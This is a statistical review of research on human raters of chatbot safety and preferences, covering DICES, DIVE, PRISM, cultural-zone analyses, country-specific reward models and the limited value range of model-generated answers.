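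The companies may already hold much of the missing data. Salomons had to install surveillance software before starting work, and Katya's contract also required monitoring software. A contracting firm could replace names with codes and publish, for each label, the minutes since the rater's last break and the number of items rated so far that day. Researchers could then compare each rater's labels at different times, on similar prompts and the same version of the chatbot. If preferences stayed the same from the first hour to the last, the case for a rater-state effect would be much weaker. If they changed, an experiment with randomly assigned shift lengths could test whether working hours caused the change.

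## Safety ratings of chatbot conversations by US and Indian raters

Companies rarely publish their raters' hours, but there is better public data on raters' backgrounds. In *DICES Dataset* (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), mostly at Google, released about 2.4 million answers to safety questions about chatbot conversations, along with each rater's country, gender, age and ethnicity. They wanted to know whether people from different groups disagree about which replies are unsafe.

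### The two parts of DICES

The conversations come from the development of LaMDA, an early Google chatbot. In conversations of up to five turns, people tried to provoke it into saying something harmful. The raters judged the chatbot's last reply in each conversation.

In the first part, 173 people in the United States and India rated 990 conversations. Each person rated only some of them, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings. In the second part, 123 people in the United States each rated all 350 conversations. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of Asian, Black, Latino and White raters across three age groups. They removed 19 people for poor work, such as rating suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. That left 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial raters.

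Raters answered 24 safety questions about each reply in the first part and 16 in the second, on subjects such as violence, bias and misinformation. A single "yes" made the whole verdict "unsafe", so occasional mistakes add up. If a rater wrongly answers "yes" 1% of the time, independently on each question, they will label 15% of safe replies unsafe with 16 questions and 21% with 24. The unsafe rates in the two parts are therefore not directly comparable.

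The median rating in the second part took two minutes, so a rater working at that pace needed about 12 hours to finish. Other researchers could check whether verdicts drifted as the work went on, because the dataset includes the time of each of these ratings.

### Why three to five ratings are too few

Most safety projects collect three to five ratings per item. Suppose that 60% of a population would call a reply unsafe and the rest would call it safe. A majority vote among five people picked at random would come out "safe" 32% of the time. With three people the figure is 35%, and with 101 it is about 2%. Unanimous votes can also mislead, because three raters will all agree a quarter of the time even if opinion is evenly split.

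Close splits were common in the first part of DICES. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023) analysed a round in which each conversation received 40 ratings. In about a quarter of the conversations, "safe" and "unsafe" each got between 15 and 25 votes.

Comparing groups takes even more ratings. A panel of five that covers five ethnic groups has only one rater from each. If the one Black rater gives an unusual verdict, nobody can tell whether other Black raters would agree.

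### Agreement within each country

The same analysis measured how much pairs of raters disagreed about a conversation. It coded each answer as three entries ("unsafe", "safe" and "unsure"), so 24 questions gave each rater 72 entries, and a disagreement on one question made two entries differ. The average distance was 0.0297 between US raters and 0.0644 between Indian raters. If these are shares of the 72 entries, two US raters disagreed on about 1.1 of the 24 questions on average, and two Indian raters on about 2.3.

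Indian men disagreed with one another most, on about 3.1 questions, compared with 1.7 for Indian women and 1.1 for both US men and US women. Disagreement was especially high among Indian men from the smaller of two recruitment pools, but that pool had only 12 Indian raters in total, so one or two unusual raters could have had a large effect. In the larger pool, Indian raters still disagreed on more questions than US raters did (1.6 versus 0.7).

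The measure of disagreement isn't corrected for chance, so the lower figure for US raters doesn't show that they had a clearer shared idea of safety. If US raters answered "yes" at random to 2.3% of questions and Indian raters to 5.1%, pairs of US raters would disagree on 1.1 questions and pairs of Indian raters on 2.3, matching the observed figures. The comparison also can't separate the effect of country from first language and familiarity with American slang.

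Nineteen raters took part in two rounds, four months apart. Eight changed fewer than ten answers, while the least consistent changed 3,199. Raters gave about 10,000 answers per round on average, so that person may have changed a third of their answers. Individuals differed so much that a comparison of small groups can easily depend on who happens to be in them.

### Gender, age and ethnicity in the United States

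To compare groups in the second part, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, measured agreement among a group's members and between members and everyone else. Both measures correct for chance. Dividing the first by the second gives the group association index:

index = agreement within the group / agreement with other raters

An index above 1 means that a group's members agree more with one another than with outsiders. The researchers tested each result by repeatedly shuffling the raters' demographic profiles and checking how often the shuffled data gave a result as extreme.

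| Raters | Number | Agreement within group | Agreement with others | Index |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All men | 47 | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 |
| All women | 57 | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| Latino women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

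Neither gender nor age alone had a significant effect, but differences were larger when gender was combined with ethnicity. White men agreed with one another unusually often, partly because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", compared with about twice as often in the whole pool. White women agreed more with other raters than with one another, so "White women" was not a useful category for predicting these ratings.

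The groups are very small, however. Only the index for White men stayed significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and that group had nine raters. The ranking of groups also depends on the measure. Aroyo and colleagues found that Latino raters agreed most on a chance-corrected measure, but White raters agreed most by the share of raters who chose the most popular answer.

### The "lynching tree" conversation

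Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, describe a conversation that divided raters. A user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and eight were unsure. Among the White raters, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% among the Black raters. The researchers suggest that the history of racial violence against Black Americans explains the difference.

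Those percentages represent nine of 25 White raters and 16 of 23 Black raters. The standard error of each share is

√(0.36 × 0.64 / 25) ≈ 0.096 and √(0.70 × 0.30 / 23) ≈ 0.096

or nearly ten percentage points. The usual 95% ranges run from about 17% to 55% for White raters and from 51% to 88% for Black raters. The gap between them is 34 points, with a range from about 7 to 60. So there probably is a real difference, but the data say little about its size.

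The researchers also chose this conversation as an illustration, and a gap this large would appear in about 2% of conversations, or seven of the 350, even if the two groups had identical views. The subject makes chance a less likely explanation than it would be for a conversation about football. The other gaps in the example are much weaker evidence. Among women, 61% rated the reply unsafe, compared with 55% of men, but that difference has a standard error of ten percentage points.

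### What the multilevel model adds

A single conversation can't settle whether groups differ, so Homan and colleagues combined all 1,340 conversations in one model. In simplified form:

tendency to say "unsafe" = overall level + rater's offset + conversation's offset + effects of the rater's groups

As in the Bing analysis, the model includes a baseline for each rater, so 350 ratings from one strict person don't count as the views of 350 people.

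It estimates these baselines by partial pooling, which pulls each one towards the average, more strongly when there is less data. Suppose the average rater calls 33% of replies unsafe and raters' true rates typically vary by 15 points around that average. Someone who marks six of ten replies unsafe has a raw rate of 60% but an estimated rate of about 47%. Someone who marks 210 of 350 unsafe has the same raw rate but an estimated rate of 59%.

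The model also allows the effect of a combined identity, such as being a South Asian woman, to differ from the sum of the separate ethnicity and gender effects. Neither ethnicity nor gender clearly mattered alone, but South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call replies unsafe. East Asian women were about 54% less likely to do so than White men. A model with only separate effects for ethnicity and gender would miss that contrast.

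There are good reasons not to rely on the individual estimates. The model has no term for country, and most of the 46 South Asian raters probably lived in India, so their result may partly reflect where they lived. The model also estimates that Indigenous raters without a college education are 3.1 times as likely as comparable White raters to call a reply unsafe, but the plausible range runs from 0.8 to 15.7 times, and there were only ten Indigenous raters across all education levels. Partial pooling offers little protection against such small samples because the model applies it to individual raters and conversations, not to the demographic groups.

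The researchers acknowledge that adding combined identities to the model barely improved its predictions. The paper's results on age are also contradictory. One passage reports that older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings, while another reports that younger raters were more likely to say "unsafe".

The data cleaning may also have affected the results. The team flagged raters who disagreed with others unusually often, which could include people with rare but sincere views. However, they checked each flagged person's answers by hand before excluding anyone.

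### Turning 104 ratings into one verdict

A developer who needs a single label for the lynching reply has several ways to get one:

| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of all raters | 59% say unsafe | Unsafe |
| More than half, after reweighting to 60% White and 12% Black | 48% say unsafe | Not unsafe |
| At least two-thirds of all raters | 59% say unsafe | Not unsafe |
| At least two-thirds of any ethnic group | 70% of Black raters say unsafe | Unsafe |
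| Keep the full distribution | 59% unsafe, 34% safe, 8% unsure | None yet |

The second row uses roughly the ethnic mix of the US population. DICES balanced its ethnic groups, so only 24% of its raters were White. Raising that share to 60% changes the majority verdict.

A majority vote is simple, gives every rater equal weight and isn't easily swayed by a few careless ones. It works well when the question has a correct answer and most raters know it. But when a reply mainly hurts a small group, that group will usually lose the vote. Prabhakaran and colleagues criticise majority voting for this reason.

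Letting any group trigger an "unsafe" verdict protects people who may recognise a harm that others overlook, but it can cause false alarms, particularly when groups are small. If 40% of people in every group would consider a reply unsafe, the groups don't differ. Yet with five groups of 20 raters, there is a 49% chance that at least one group will produce an unsafe majority by luck. With groups of 200, the chance is below 1%. The rule therefore needs far more raters than DICES had, and whoever applies it must decide which groups count.

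The full distribution of ratings shows the difference between a reply that nearly everyone accepts and one that divides raters evenly. A developer can train a model to predict the share of raters who choose each rating, overall or within each group, instead of a single label. The chatbot must still either send or withhold the reply, so someone has to choose a cut-off.

It makes sense to store the distribution of ratings and set the cut-off for blocking a response according to how much harm a mistake would do. Objections from one group should be enough to block a cheerful reply about a lynching tree, since users lose almost nothing without it, but blocking accurate medical advice because some people find the subject offensive could do real harm.

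### Experts and ordinary raters

Safety specialists at Google also labelled the 350 conversations. One specialist rated each conversation, and a panel of five checked the label. The specialists' label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34% of conversations. Only the specialists called the reply unsafe in 30% of conversations, and only the crowd did in 4%.

A company that used only crowd votes would have passed about 105 replies that its specialists considered unsafe. But these specialists also help write the company's rating guidelines, so their labels partly measure whether a reply follows company policy rather than whether users would feel harmed.

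Experts don't always agree with one another either. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI answers to mental health questions. Their reliability scores were between 0.09 and 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is often the minimum acceptable. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, one put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasised cultural context. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each view is, but their disagreement shows that hiring experts won't necessarily produce a single standard.

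### Images that policy raters passed

In a later study of AI-generated images, the experts were usually the more lenient group. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, describe DIVE, a dataset of 1,000 images and the prompts that produced them. They recruited people in the United States and Britain from 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. The 637 raters who passed quality checks each rated about 50 images and spent an average of 37 minutes on the study, so fatigue is less of a concern than in DICES.

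Raters scored each image from 0 to 4 for how harmful it was to them and how harmful others would find it. On average, women rated harm to themselves higher than men did (1.08 against 0.85), and Black raters rated it higher than White raters did (1.20 against 0.77). These gaps were smaller for harm to others. Age made almost no difference to the averages.

Agreement across all raters was 0.24. On the same index used in *GRASP*, Black raters aged 18 to 27 were the most distinctive group. Their agreement was 0.33 among themselves and 0.24 with others, which gave an index of 1.38. Young raters as a whole had an index of 1.04, so grouping raters by age alone would have hidden this difference.

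Other patterns from DICES did not reappear in DIVE. The index for White men fell from 1.26 to 1.02, while the index for White women rose from 0.75 to 1.14. Images may divide people differently from text, and some of the DICES raters may have been unusual. DIVE had about 64 people for each combination of ethnicity and gender, so its figures depend less on a few individuals. Whatever the reason for the differences, a company shouldn't assume that a group will behave the same way in another task.

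The images came from a public contest to find innocent-looking prompts that produced harmful images. Five raters trained in safety policy had already judged each image. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), an earlier report by Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, found that a quarter of the images were rated safe by most policy raters but unsafe by the diverse raters. They disagreed most over bias and stereotypes. One rater objected to an image that showed Argentinians as poor, and another to a sexualised image of a secretary.

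Automatic filters also tended to miss bias. Two AI safety classifiers and the policy raters all passed 68% of the images in the bias category (307 of 450), compared with 38% of the sexually explicit images and 35% of the violent ones.

These figures don't show how often policy raters miss harms in ordinary work. The researchers deliberately favoured images that had caused disagreement, and all five policy raters had called 366 of the 1,000 safe. The comparison also used the higher of each diverse rater's two harm scores, which makes an unsafe verdict more likely. Since nobody recorded the policy raters' backgrounds, the study can't separate the effects of their training from those of their culture.

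To estimate what diversity adds, the researchers simulated panels by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. They then looked for images that the first panel would usually flag and the second would usually pass. Panels of Black, Latino or South Asian raters each caught 24 to 28 such images in the bias category, about 6% of the total. The gain is modest, but a panel without those raters would probably have missed these images.

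### Newer chatbots

The LaMDA conversations look dated now because current chatbots write much longer answers and are harder to provoke with a crude remark. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well AI models predict human answers, reproduces a LaMDA conversation in which the user says that everything is fine and the chatbot replies that the user doesn't have to talk to it if they don't want to. With current chatbots, the danger may lie in one wrong dose in a page of medical advice, or in encouragement that builds up over weeks, and a rater can't find such problems by reading one short reply.

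We can therefore learn almost nothing about today's chatbots from the share of unsafe replies in DICES, and the differences it found between particular groups need new tests. The case for more ratings applies to any chatbot, because five raters will misjudge a 60–40 split about a third of the time whatever they are rating. Raters also still disagree about answers from better models, as the three psychiatrists did about answers from four more recent models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet.

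DICES also doesn't separate the effects of country and ethnicity, because it balanced its raters by country in one part and by ethnicity in the other. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) reviewed the available safety datasets and found none that stratified raters by both cultural background and demographics. It is still unclear, for example, whether a young South Asian woman in Chicago would judge a chatbot more like her White neighbours or a woman her age in Delhi.

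## Harm ratings across countries and cultural zones

DICES had raters in only two countries. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to chatbots and score the answers. Ghafouri and colleagues later used some of these scores to show how inconsistent raters can be. Other researchers have used PRISM to ask whether people from different parts of the world see different amounts of harm in chatbots' answers, and whether a reward model can learn one country's preferences.

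### PRISM's participants and conversations

In November and December 2023, workers from the crowdsourcing site Prolific filled in a survey about their background, values and views on how an AI should behave. They then held up to six conversations with chatbots chosen at random from 21 models. A code links each person's survey to their ratings so that researchers can compare them. What people said they wanted was only weakly related to what their ratings showed they preferred.

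There were three types of conversation, and participants held two of each. In unguided conversations, they could talk about anything. In values-guided conversations, they raised something important to them, such as work, religion or family. In controversy-guided conversations, they chose a subject that people in their community or country would disagree on.

Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant scored each answer on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a hidden number from 1 to 100. The participant then continued the conversation with the highest-scoring model and afterwards rated it on several qualities, including safety. The whole task took 70 minutes on average. The researchers told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, partly to limit fatigue, but the answers averaged 89 words.

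The participants were spread unevenly across the 75 countries. The team recruited samples in the United States and Britain to match the census, so 338 participants were born in the United States and 292 in Britain. Only seven other birth countries had more than 20 participants, ranging from South Africa with 91 to Israel with 47. One participant was born in Brazil, nine in India and four in China, and none of those born in India or China still lived in their birth country. The team also required fluent English, and 99% of the text is in English.

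PRISM's regional groups are too small for reliable comparisons. Mistral-7B, a small open model, ranked seven places higher among African participants than overall, and Llama-7B ranked seven places lower among Asian participants. But PRISM had only 60 participants born in Asia, and Kirk and colleagues found that even random groups of 100 people produced noisy rankings.

The researchers repeatedly simulated a panel of 100 people from the US sample choosing one model for everybody. Compared with representative panels, panels of white participants chose models that suited the whole sample better but suited non-white participants worse. An average over all users would have hidden the worse result for non-white participants.

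### Countries on a cultural map

Grouping similar countries is one way to deal with the small samples. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew a map of countries using the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about subjects such as religion, family and politics. One axis runs from traditional values, such as strong religious belief and respect for authority, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and personal freedom. The two axes account for more than 70% of the variation between countries in the survey.

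Each country's position on the map comes from its people's average answers, so a devout farmer and an atheist student from the same country have the same coordinates. The map groups countries into zones according to their values and their historical, economic and religious background. Geography matters less. The Philippines, for example, is in the Latin America zone.

*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* tested whether these zones help predict safety ratings. The researchers, from Columbia University and Google DeepMind, searched more than 1,000 papers and found only eight datasets, including PRISM, DICES and DIVE, that recorded both raters' demographics and countries. For PRISM, the researchers assigned people to zones by country of birth, which predicted ratings better than country of residence.

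### Reading the PRISM estimates

The researchers subtracted each PRISM safety rating from 100 to get a harm score, then fitted a multilevel model to 7,014 scores from 1,279 people. In words:

harm = overall level + effects of ethnicity, age, gender and zone + effects of conversation type and familiarity with AI + rater's offset + chatbot's offset + error

The overall level describes a reference case, which is an unguided conversation held by a white millennial man who was born in the English-speaking zone and is unfamiliar with language models. His expected harm score is 14.7. The other estimates are differences from that reference, holding the remaining factors constant:

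| Difference from the reference | Points | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Confucian zone | 8.46 | 2.05 to 14.87 |
| Latin America | 4.67 | 0.56 to 8.78 |
| Protestant Europe | 4.31 | 1.12 to 7.49 |
| African-Islamic zone | 2.85 | −2.24 to 7.95 |
| Orthodox Europe | 2.13 | −2.79 to 7.05 |
| West and South Asia | 1.11 | −1.72 to 3.94 |
| Catholic Europe | 0.36 | −2.14 to 2.86 |
| Black raters | −3.27 | −6.61 to 0.07 |
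| Asian raters | −0.53 | −4.09 to 3.03 |
| Women | −3.34 | −4.84 to −1.83 |
| Values-guided conversation | 1.98 | 1.12 to 2.83 |
| Controversy-guided conversation | 6.08 | 5.22 to 6.94 |

Three of the seven zones have intervals that exclude zero. The Confucian zone has the largest estimate but also the widest interval, and PRISM has only 25 participants born in Japan, South Korea, China or Hong Kong. Among the ethnic groups, only Indigenous raters clearly differed from white raters. Their harm scores were about 12 points lower, but PRISM has only eight Indigenous raters. Women gave lower harm scores than men, whereas in DIVE they gave images higher harm scores than men did.

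Controversial conversations raised harm scores by about six points, and this estimate is much more precise than the estimate for any zone. Most participants held all three types of conversation, so the model could compare the same person's scores across types. Each participant was born in only one zone, so the zone estimates depend on comparing different people.

The researchers also fitted a version of the model in which the effect of a zone could vary with ethnicity, age and gender. In that version, Protestant Europe is the only zone whose interval excludes zero, with a difference of 5.86 points (0.62 to 11.11), but this figure is for white millennial men. For white millennial women, the model adds an adjustment of −6.76 (−13.79 to 0.26), which leaves a difference of −0.90. The adjustment is uncertain, and the extra terms did not significantly improve the fit, so the simpler version is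 the better guide.

Even in the simpler version, the differences between zones may come from what people talked about rather than how they judged it, because PRISM participants rated their own conversations. Kirk and colleagues found, for example, that people from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. The statistical model accounts for the type of conversation but not the topic. Participants also rated the safety of only the AI model they had liked best, so the harm scores provide little information about answers they had rejected.

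Adding cultural zones to a model that already included demographics improved its predictions in six of the eight datasets. The exceptions were DIVE, whose raters all lived in the United States or Britain, and a hate speech dataset in which 97% of raters came from one zone. The researchers conclude that safety projects should recruit for both cultural and demographic diversity.

The effect of cultural zone clearly depended on the rater's demographics in only one of the eight datasets, D3. D3 has about 153,000 ratings of offensive language by 4,300 people in 21 countries. It is the largest dataset and the only one with age and gender balanced within each zone. The others may have been too small or uneven to reveal such a pattern.

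### Group averages and individual raters

Assuming that a group's average rating also holds for its individual members is an example of the ecological fallacy. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much group membership helps predict individual ratings by adding components for sociodemographic groups to models that predict how each rater will label toxic content. The additions didn't significantly improve the predictions, and the researchers concluded that individual ratings depend on much more than sociodemographics.

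The PRISM estimates support that conclusion. After the model accounts for zones and demographics, raters' personal baselines still have a standard deviation of 11.6 points. If the baselines follow a bell curve, a random rater from Protestant Europe would have a higher baseline than a demographically similar rater from the English-speaking zone only 60% of the time. Adding zones to a model that already included demographics reduced the unexplained variation between PRISM raters by about 1%.

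Groups can still matter even if they predict individual ratings poorly. Adding a rater's group to a model trained on that person's earlier labels may not improve its predictions, because those labels already reflect any influence the group had. But a company recruiting new raters doesn't have earlier labels from them.

A small average difference can also come from large differences on a few items. Suppose that two zones give identical harm scores to 90 answers and differ by 43 points on another ten. The average difference is 4.3 points, the same as the estimate for Protestant Europe. The model for PRISM adds the same number of points to every conversation, so it can't distinguish this pattern from a slight difference on every answer. Telling them apart requires people from several cultures to rate the same items.

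### Harms that only some raters recognise

Six of the eight datasets allowed this comparison. To get enough ratings per item, the researchers replaced the zones with the four quadrants of the cultural map. They estimated, for each quadrant, the probability that most people there would consider an item harmful, and called the item culturally sensitive if it was more likely than not that only one quadrant would object.

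One comment in D3 expressed disgust at the Roman Catholic Church for being so slow to "wise up". None of the eight raters from secular, self-expression countries found it offensive, but all five from traditional, self-expression countries did. A post in another dataset that praised Uganda for fighting homosexuality offended 11 of 15 raters from secular, self-expression countries and one of five from secular countries with survival values. Raters from different quadrants take offense at different subjects, so a panel drawn from any single quadrant would miss some content that others find offensive.

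Between 10.9% and 13.9% of items were culturally sensitive in the DIVE, DICES, D3 and CREHate datasets. The paper's conclusion describes this as about 10% of unsafe items, but the percentages are shares of all items with enough ratings, including safe ones.

Some of these items probably reflect chance. If half the people in every quadrant would call an item harmful, the rule would still label it culturally sensitive 26% of the time with eight raters in each of two quadrants. If only a fifth would call it harmful, the figure is 2%. When the researchers required a probability above 70% instead of 50%, the overall rate fell to about 3%. The true share is therefore uncertain, but examples as lopsided as the comment about the church are unlikely to be due to chance.

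Recruiting raters from the missing quadrant wouldn't be enough to catch these items, because raters from the other quadrants could still outvote them. But *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* warns that always siding with the quadrant that objects could lead to censorship and needless refusals. Blocking every harsh remark about a church would suppress legitimate criticism in countries where few people mind it.

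Automatic filters also detect local harms less reliably than global ones, which people recognise everywhere. The researchers trained two language models on D3 comments. The models separated harmful comments from harmless ones fairly well when the harmful comments had offended all the quadrants, but performance fell by about 15% when the comments had offended only one. In the one-quadrant case, the models scored 0.71 and 0.72 on F1, a measure that combines missed harms and false alarms. Labelling every comment harmful would score about 0.67.

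Training on local harms also helped the models recognise global ones, but training on global harms didn't help with local ones. Developers therefore can't rely on a filter trained only on harms that everyone recognises to catch local ones. The data were online comments, not chatbot answers, but a chatbot's safety filter could easily have the same weakness.

### Reward models for single countries

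A developer could try to respect local differences by training a separate reward model for each country. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) did this with PRISM ratings from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. Starting from two existing "global" reward models, an older one from the OpenAssistant project and the newer Tulu 3, the study compared ordinary training on a country's ratings with its own method, SCPO.

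SCPO's full version has two steps. It first discards pairs of answers on which the global model already agrees with the local rater, since these teach it little about the country. It then gives each remaining pair a weight:

weight = e^((score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer) / β)

The scores come from the global model, and β controls how quickly the weight falls from its maximum of 1. With β at 1, a pair counts for 37% of its full value if the global model scores the rejected answer one point higher than the chosen one, and for 5% if the gap is three points.

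The table shows how often each reward model predicted the local rater's choice, averaged over the seven countries. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Starting model | No local training | Ordinary local training | Best version of SCPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAssistant | 58.6% | 62.1% | 63.4% |
| Tulu 3 | 62.6% | 62.9% | 63.0% |

Local training clearly helped the older model but made almost no difference to the newer one, Tulu 3. Without any local ratings, Tulu 3 did about as well as the older model after ordinary training on each country's ratings. Much of the older model's improvement may therefore have come from learning what people generally like in a chatbot's answer, or what PRISM participants like. Training the model for Chile on the same amount of Australian data instead would help settle this. If it predicted Chilean choices equally well, little of the improvement would be specific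 to Chile.

Mexico is a possible exception. One version of SCPO raised the older model's accuracy there from 51.6% to 67.7%, while Tulu 3 started at the same level and never rose above 54%. That could mean the older model learned something specific to Mexican raters. But the researchers set aside only 15% of each country's participants for testing, about ten people in Mexico and seven in Israel, so one or two people with unusual tastes could change a country's result considerably.

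Oh and colleagues also tested the older model on international opinion surveys, comparing its scores for the possible answers with the share of people in each country who chose them. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, the average across Chile, Australia, Mexico and Canada rose from 83.0 to 89.7, although Australia's score fell slightly. The average probably overstates the method's benefit, because these were countries where SCPO had already done best on PRISM.

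When a local rater strongly disagrees with the global model, SCPO reduces the weight of the rating. This limits the damage if the rater made a mistake or holds an extreme view. But if the rater noticed a local harm that the global model missed, SCPO gives the least weight to the ratings that a local model needs most. The researchers could check which explanation is right by asking several people from the same country to judge the pairs with the lowest weights.

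Those people would also need to judge answers in their own language. The Chilean and Mexican models learned almost entirely from English conversations, and Oh and colleagues warn against assuming these models would work in Spanish. An insult or double meaning that exists only in Spanish will rarely come up in an English conversation, so a reward model trained on PRISM has little chance to learn that Chileans or Mexicans object to it.

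## Five countries and the limited range of AI answers offered to raters

If all the answers offered to raters express much the same values, nobody can choose one that expresses different values, whatever the language. A reward model then can't learn what Chileans, for example, think of such an answer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) measured how serious this problem is by asking 15,000 people to choose between answers to everyday questions and having 21 AI models answer the same questions.

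### Four answers to everyday questions

The researchers, mostly at Meta, prepared 60 prompts of the kind people type into chatbots, such as "Who were the Normans?" and a request for story ideas. Each prompt came with four short answers from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One was the model's ordinary answer. For the other three, the researchers asked the model for different perspectives, then picked one answer from each end of a scale of values and one in between.

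For 70% of the prompts, the scale was one of the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map: traditional versus secular values, or survival versus self-expression values. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India) and matched each sample to the national population on traits such as age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 prompts in a language of their country and chose one answer to each. In India, half the participants read Hindi and half read English.

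A secular or self-expression answer scored 1, a balanced one 0.5, and a traditional or survival one 0. Averaging these scores gave each person a position on each axis. In every country, people clustered around the balanced point but spread widely in all directions.

Results were similar across the five countries, so the map revealed little about national differences here. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the prompts were everyday and non-political, while the map is based on survey questions about subjects such as God, abortion and national pride. For ordinary requests, recruiting raters from more countries may therefore add less variety than recruiting different kinds of people within each country.

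The models varied much less. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, and GPT-4o judged each answer against the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models fell on the secular and self-expression side. They were a little more spread out in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values. For instance, when asked to introduce a paper on Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B emphasized civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but free access and saving time in Hindi. The models tested, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now several generations old, and newer ones may behave differently.

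To compare people with models, the researchers took the lowest score any model had on each axis and found that only 41% of people scored at least that high on both.

### Reading the 41% figure

That figure probably overstates how badly the models suit people, because it leaves out every time someone chose Llama's ordinary answer. Americans chose that answer 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Clicking at random among the four answers would give 25%.

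Zhang and colleagues excluded choices of the ordinary answer because it usually leaned secular or towards self-expression, which gave people two options on that side and only one on the other. But the exclusion also discards the most direct evidence that many people like what the model already writes. When the researchers put those choices back, scores shifted towards self-expression, though many people in each country still leaned towards survival values and the traditional–secular axis stayed balanced.

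The small number of remaining choices is a bigger problem. Each American saw about 14 prompts on the two axes and chose something other than the ordinary answer for five or six of them, or about three per axis. A score based on three choices can easily be lopsided by luck. If everybody picked at random among the three remaining answers, 40% of people would score at or above the midpoint on both axes. Since the models' lowest scores were close to the midpoint, 41% is roughly what we would expect even if nobody had stable preferences.

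People may well have such preferences, but showing this requires testing whether their choices are consistent. A researcher could split each person's choices in half and check whether those who chose traditional answers in one half also tended to choose them in the other. Without that test, some of the apparent variety may be the kind of inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues found in repeated chatbot ratings.

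Neither problem affects the finding that the models rarely wrote traditional answers, which is what matters most for collecting preference labels.

### A preference that no panel can reveal

Suppose that a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one about giving themselves time to heal. A developer samples two answers from a chatbot and asks a rater to choose. If the chatbot writes the religious answer with probability q, the probability that the pair contains one of each is

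2q(1 − q)

With q at 4%, this is 7.7%, so only about 77 of every 1,000 pairs let a rater choose between the two kinds of reply. If a tenth of the raters prefer religious replies, they will see about eight of those 77 pairs. If q is zero, no rater will see such a pair, however large or diverse the panel is.

The remaining pairs still produce labels. A religious rater who sees two secular answers will pick the clearer or kinder one, and the reward model will learn about clarity or kindness. The label doesn't show that the rater would have preferred something else. Low scores on a slider, as in PRISM, could show that the rater disliked both answers, but not what was missing.

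A value of 4% is realistic. When the 21 models each wrote four answers independently, an average of 15% of the sets included at least one traditional answer, which is what a 4% chance per answer would produce. The figure for survival values was 30%. A higher temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, did not reliably help, since a chatbot can phrase the same secular advice in many ways.

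When Oh and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM ratings from single countries, the newer of their two starting models barely improved. People in those countries may have similar tastes, or the answers they rated may rarely have differed in ways they disagree about. More generally, if two groups of raters agree about a set of similar answers, that is weak evidence that they want the same things from a chatbot.

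### Making the candidates differ

The usual method samples each answer separately, so a model tends to repeat its most common kind of reply. Zhang and colleagues instead prompted one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

For example, GPT-4o's four ordinary replies to the message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" all began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four replies together, one offered company, one proposed talking through the task, one suggested starting with five minutes of work, and one defended slowing down.

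Across the everyday prompts, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%. The instruction didn't mention either value, so the models could evidently write such answers but rarely did by default.

The researchers then tested whether better candidate answers help a chatbot learn a preference. They took the opening prompts from PRISM and prepared three sets of candidates: independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and deliberately varied answers from Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o acted as a rater who always preferred answers expressing one value, such as tradition. GPT-4o then judged whether the trained model's answers expressed that value more than the original model's did.

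The table shows the share of comparisons that the newly trained model won, where 50% means no change. The model is Llama 3.3 70B, trained with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a chatbot using chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

| Value the simulated rater wanted | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, varied answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
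| Secular | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
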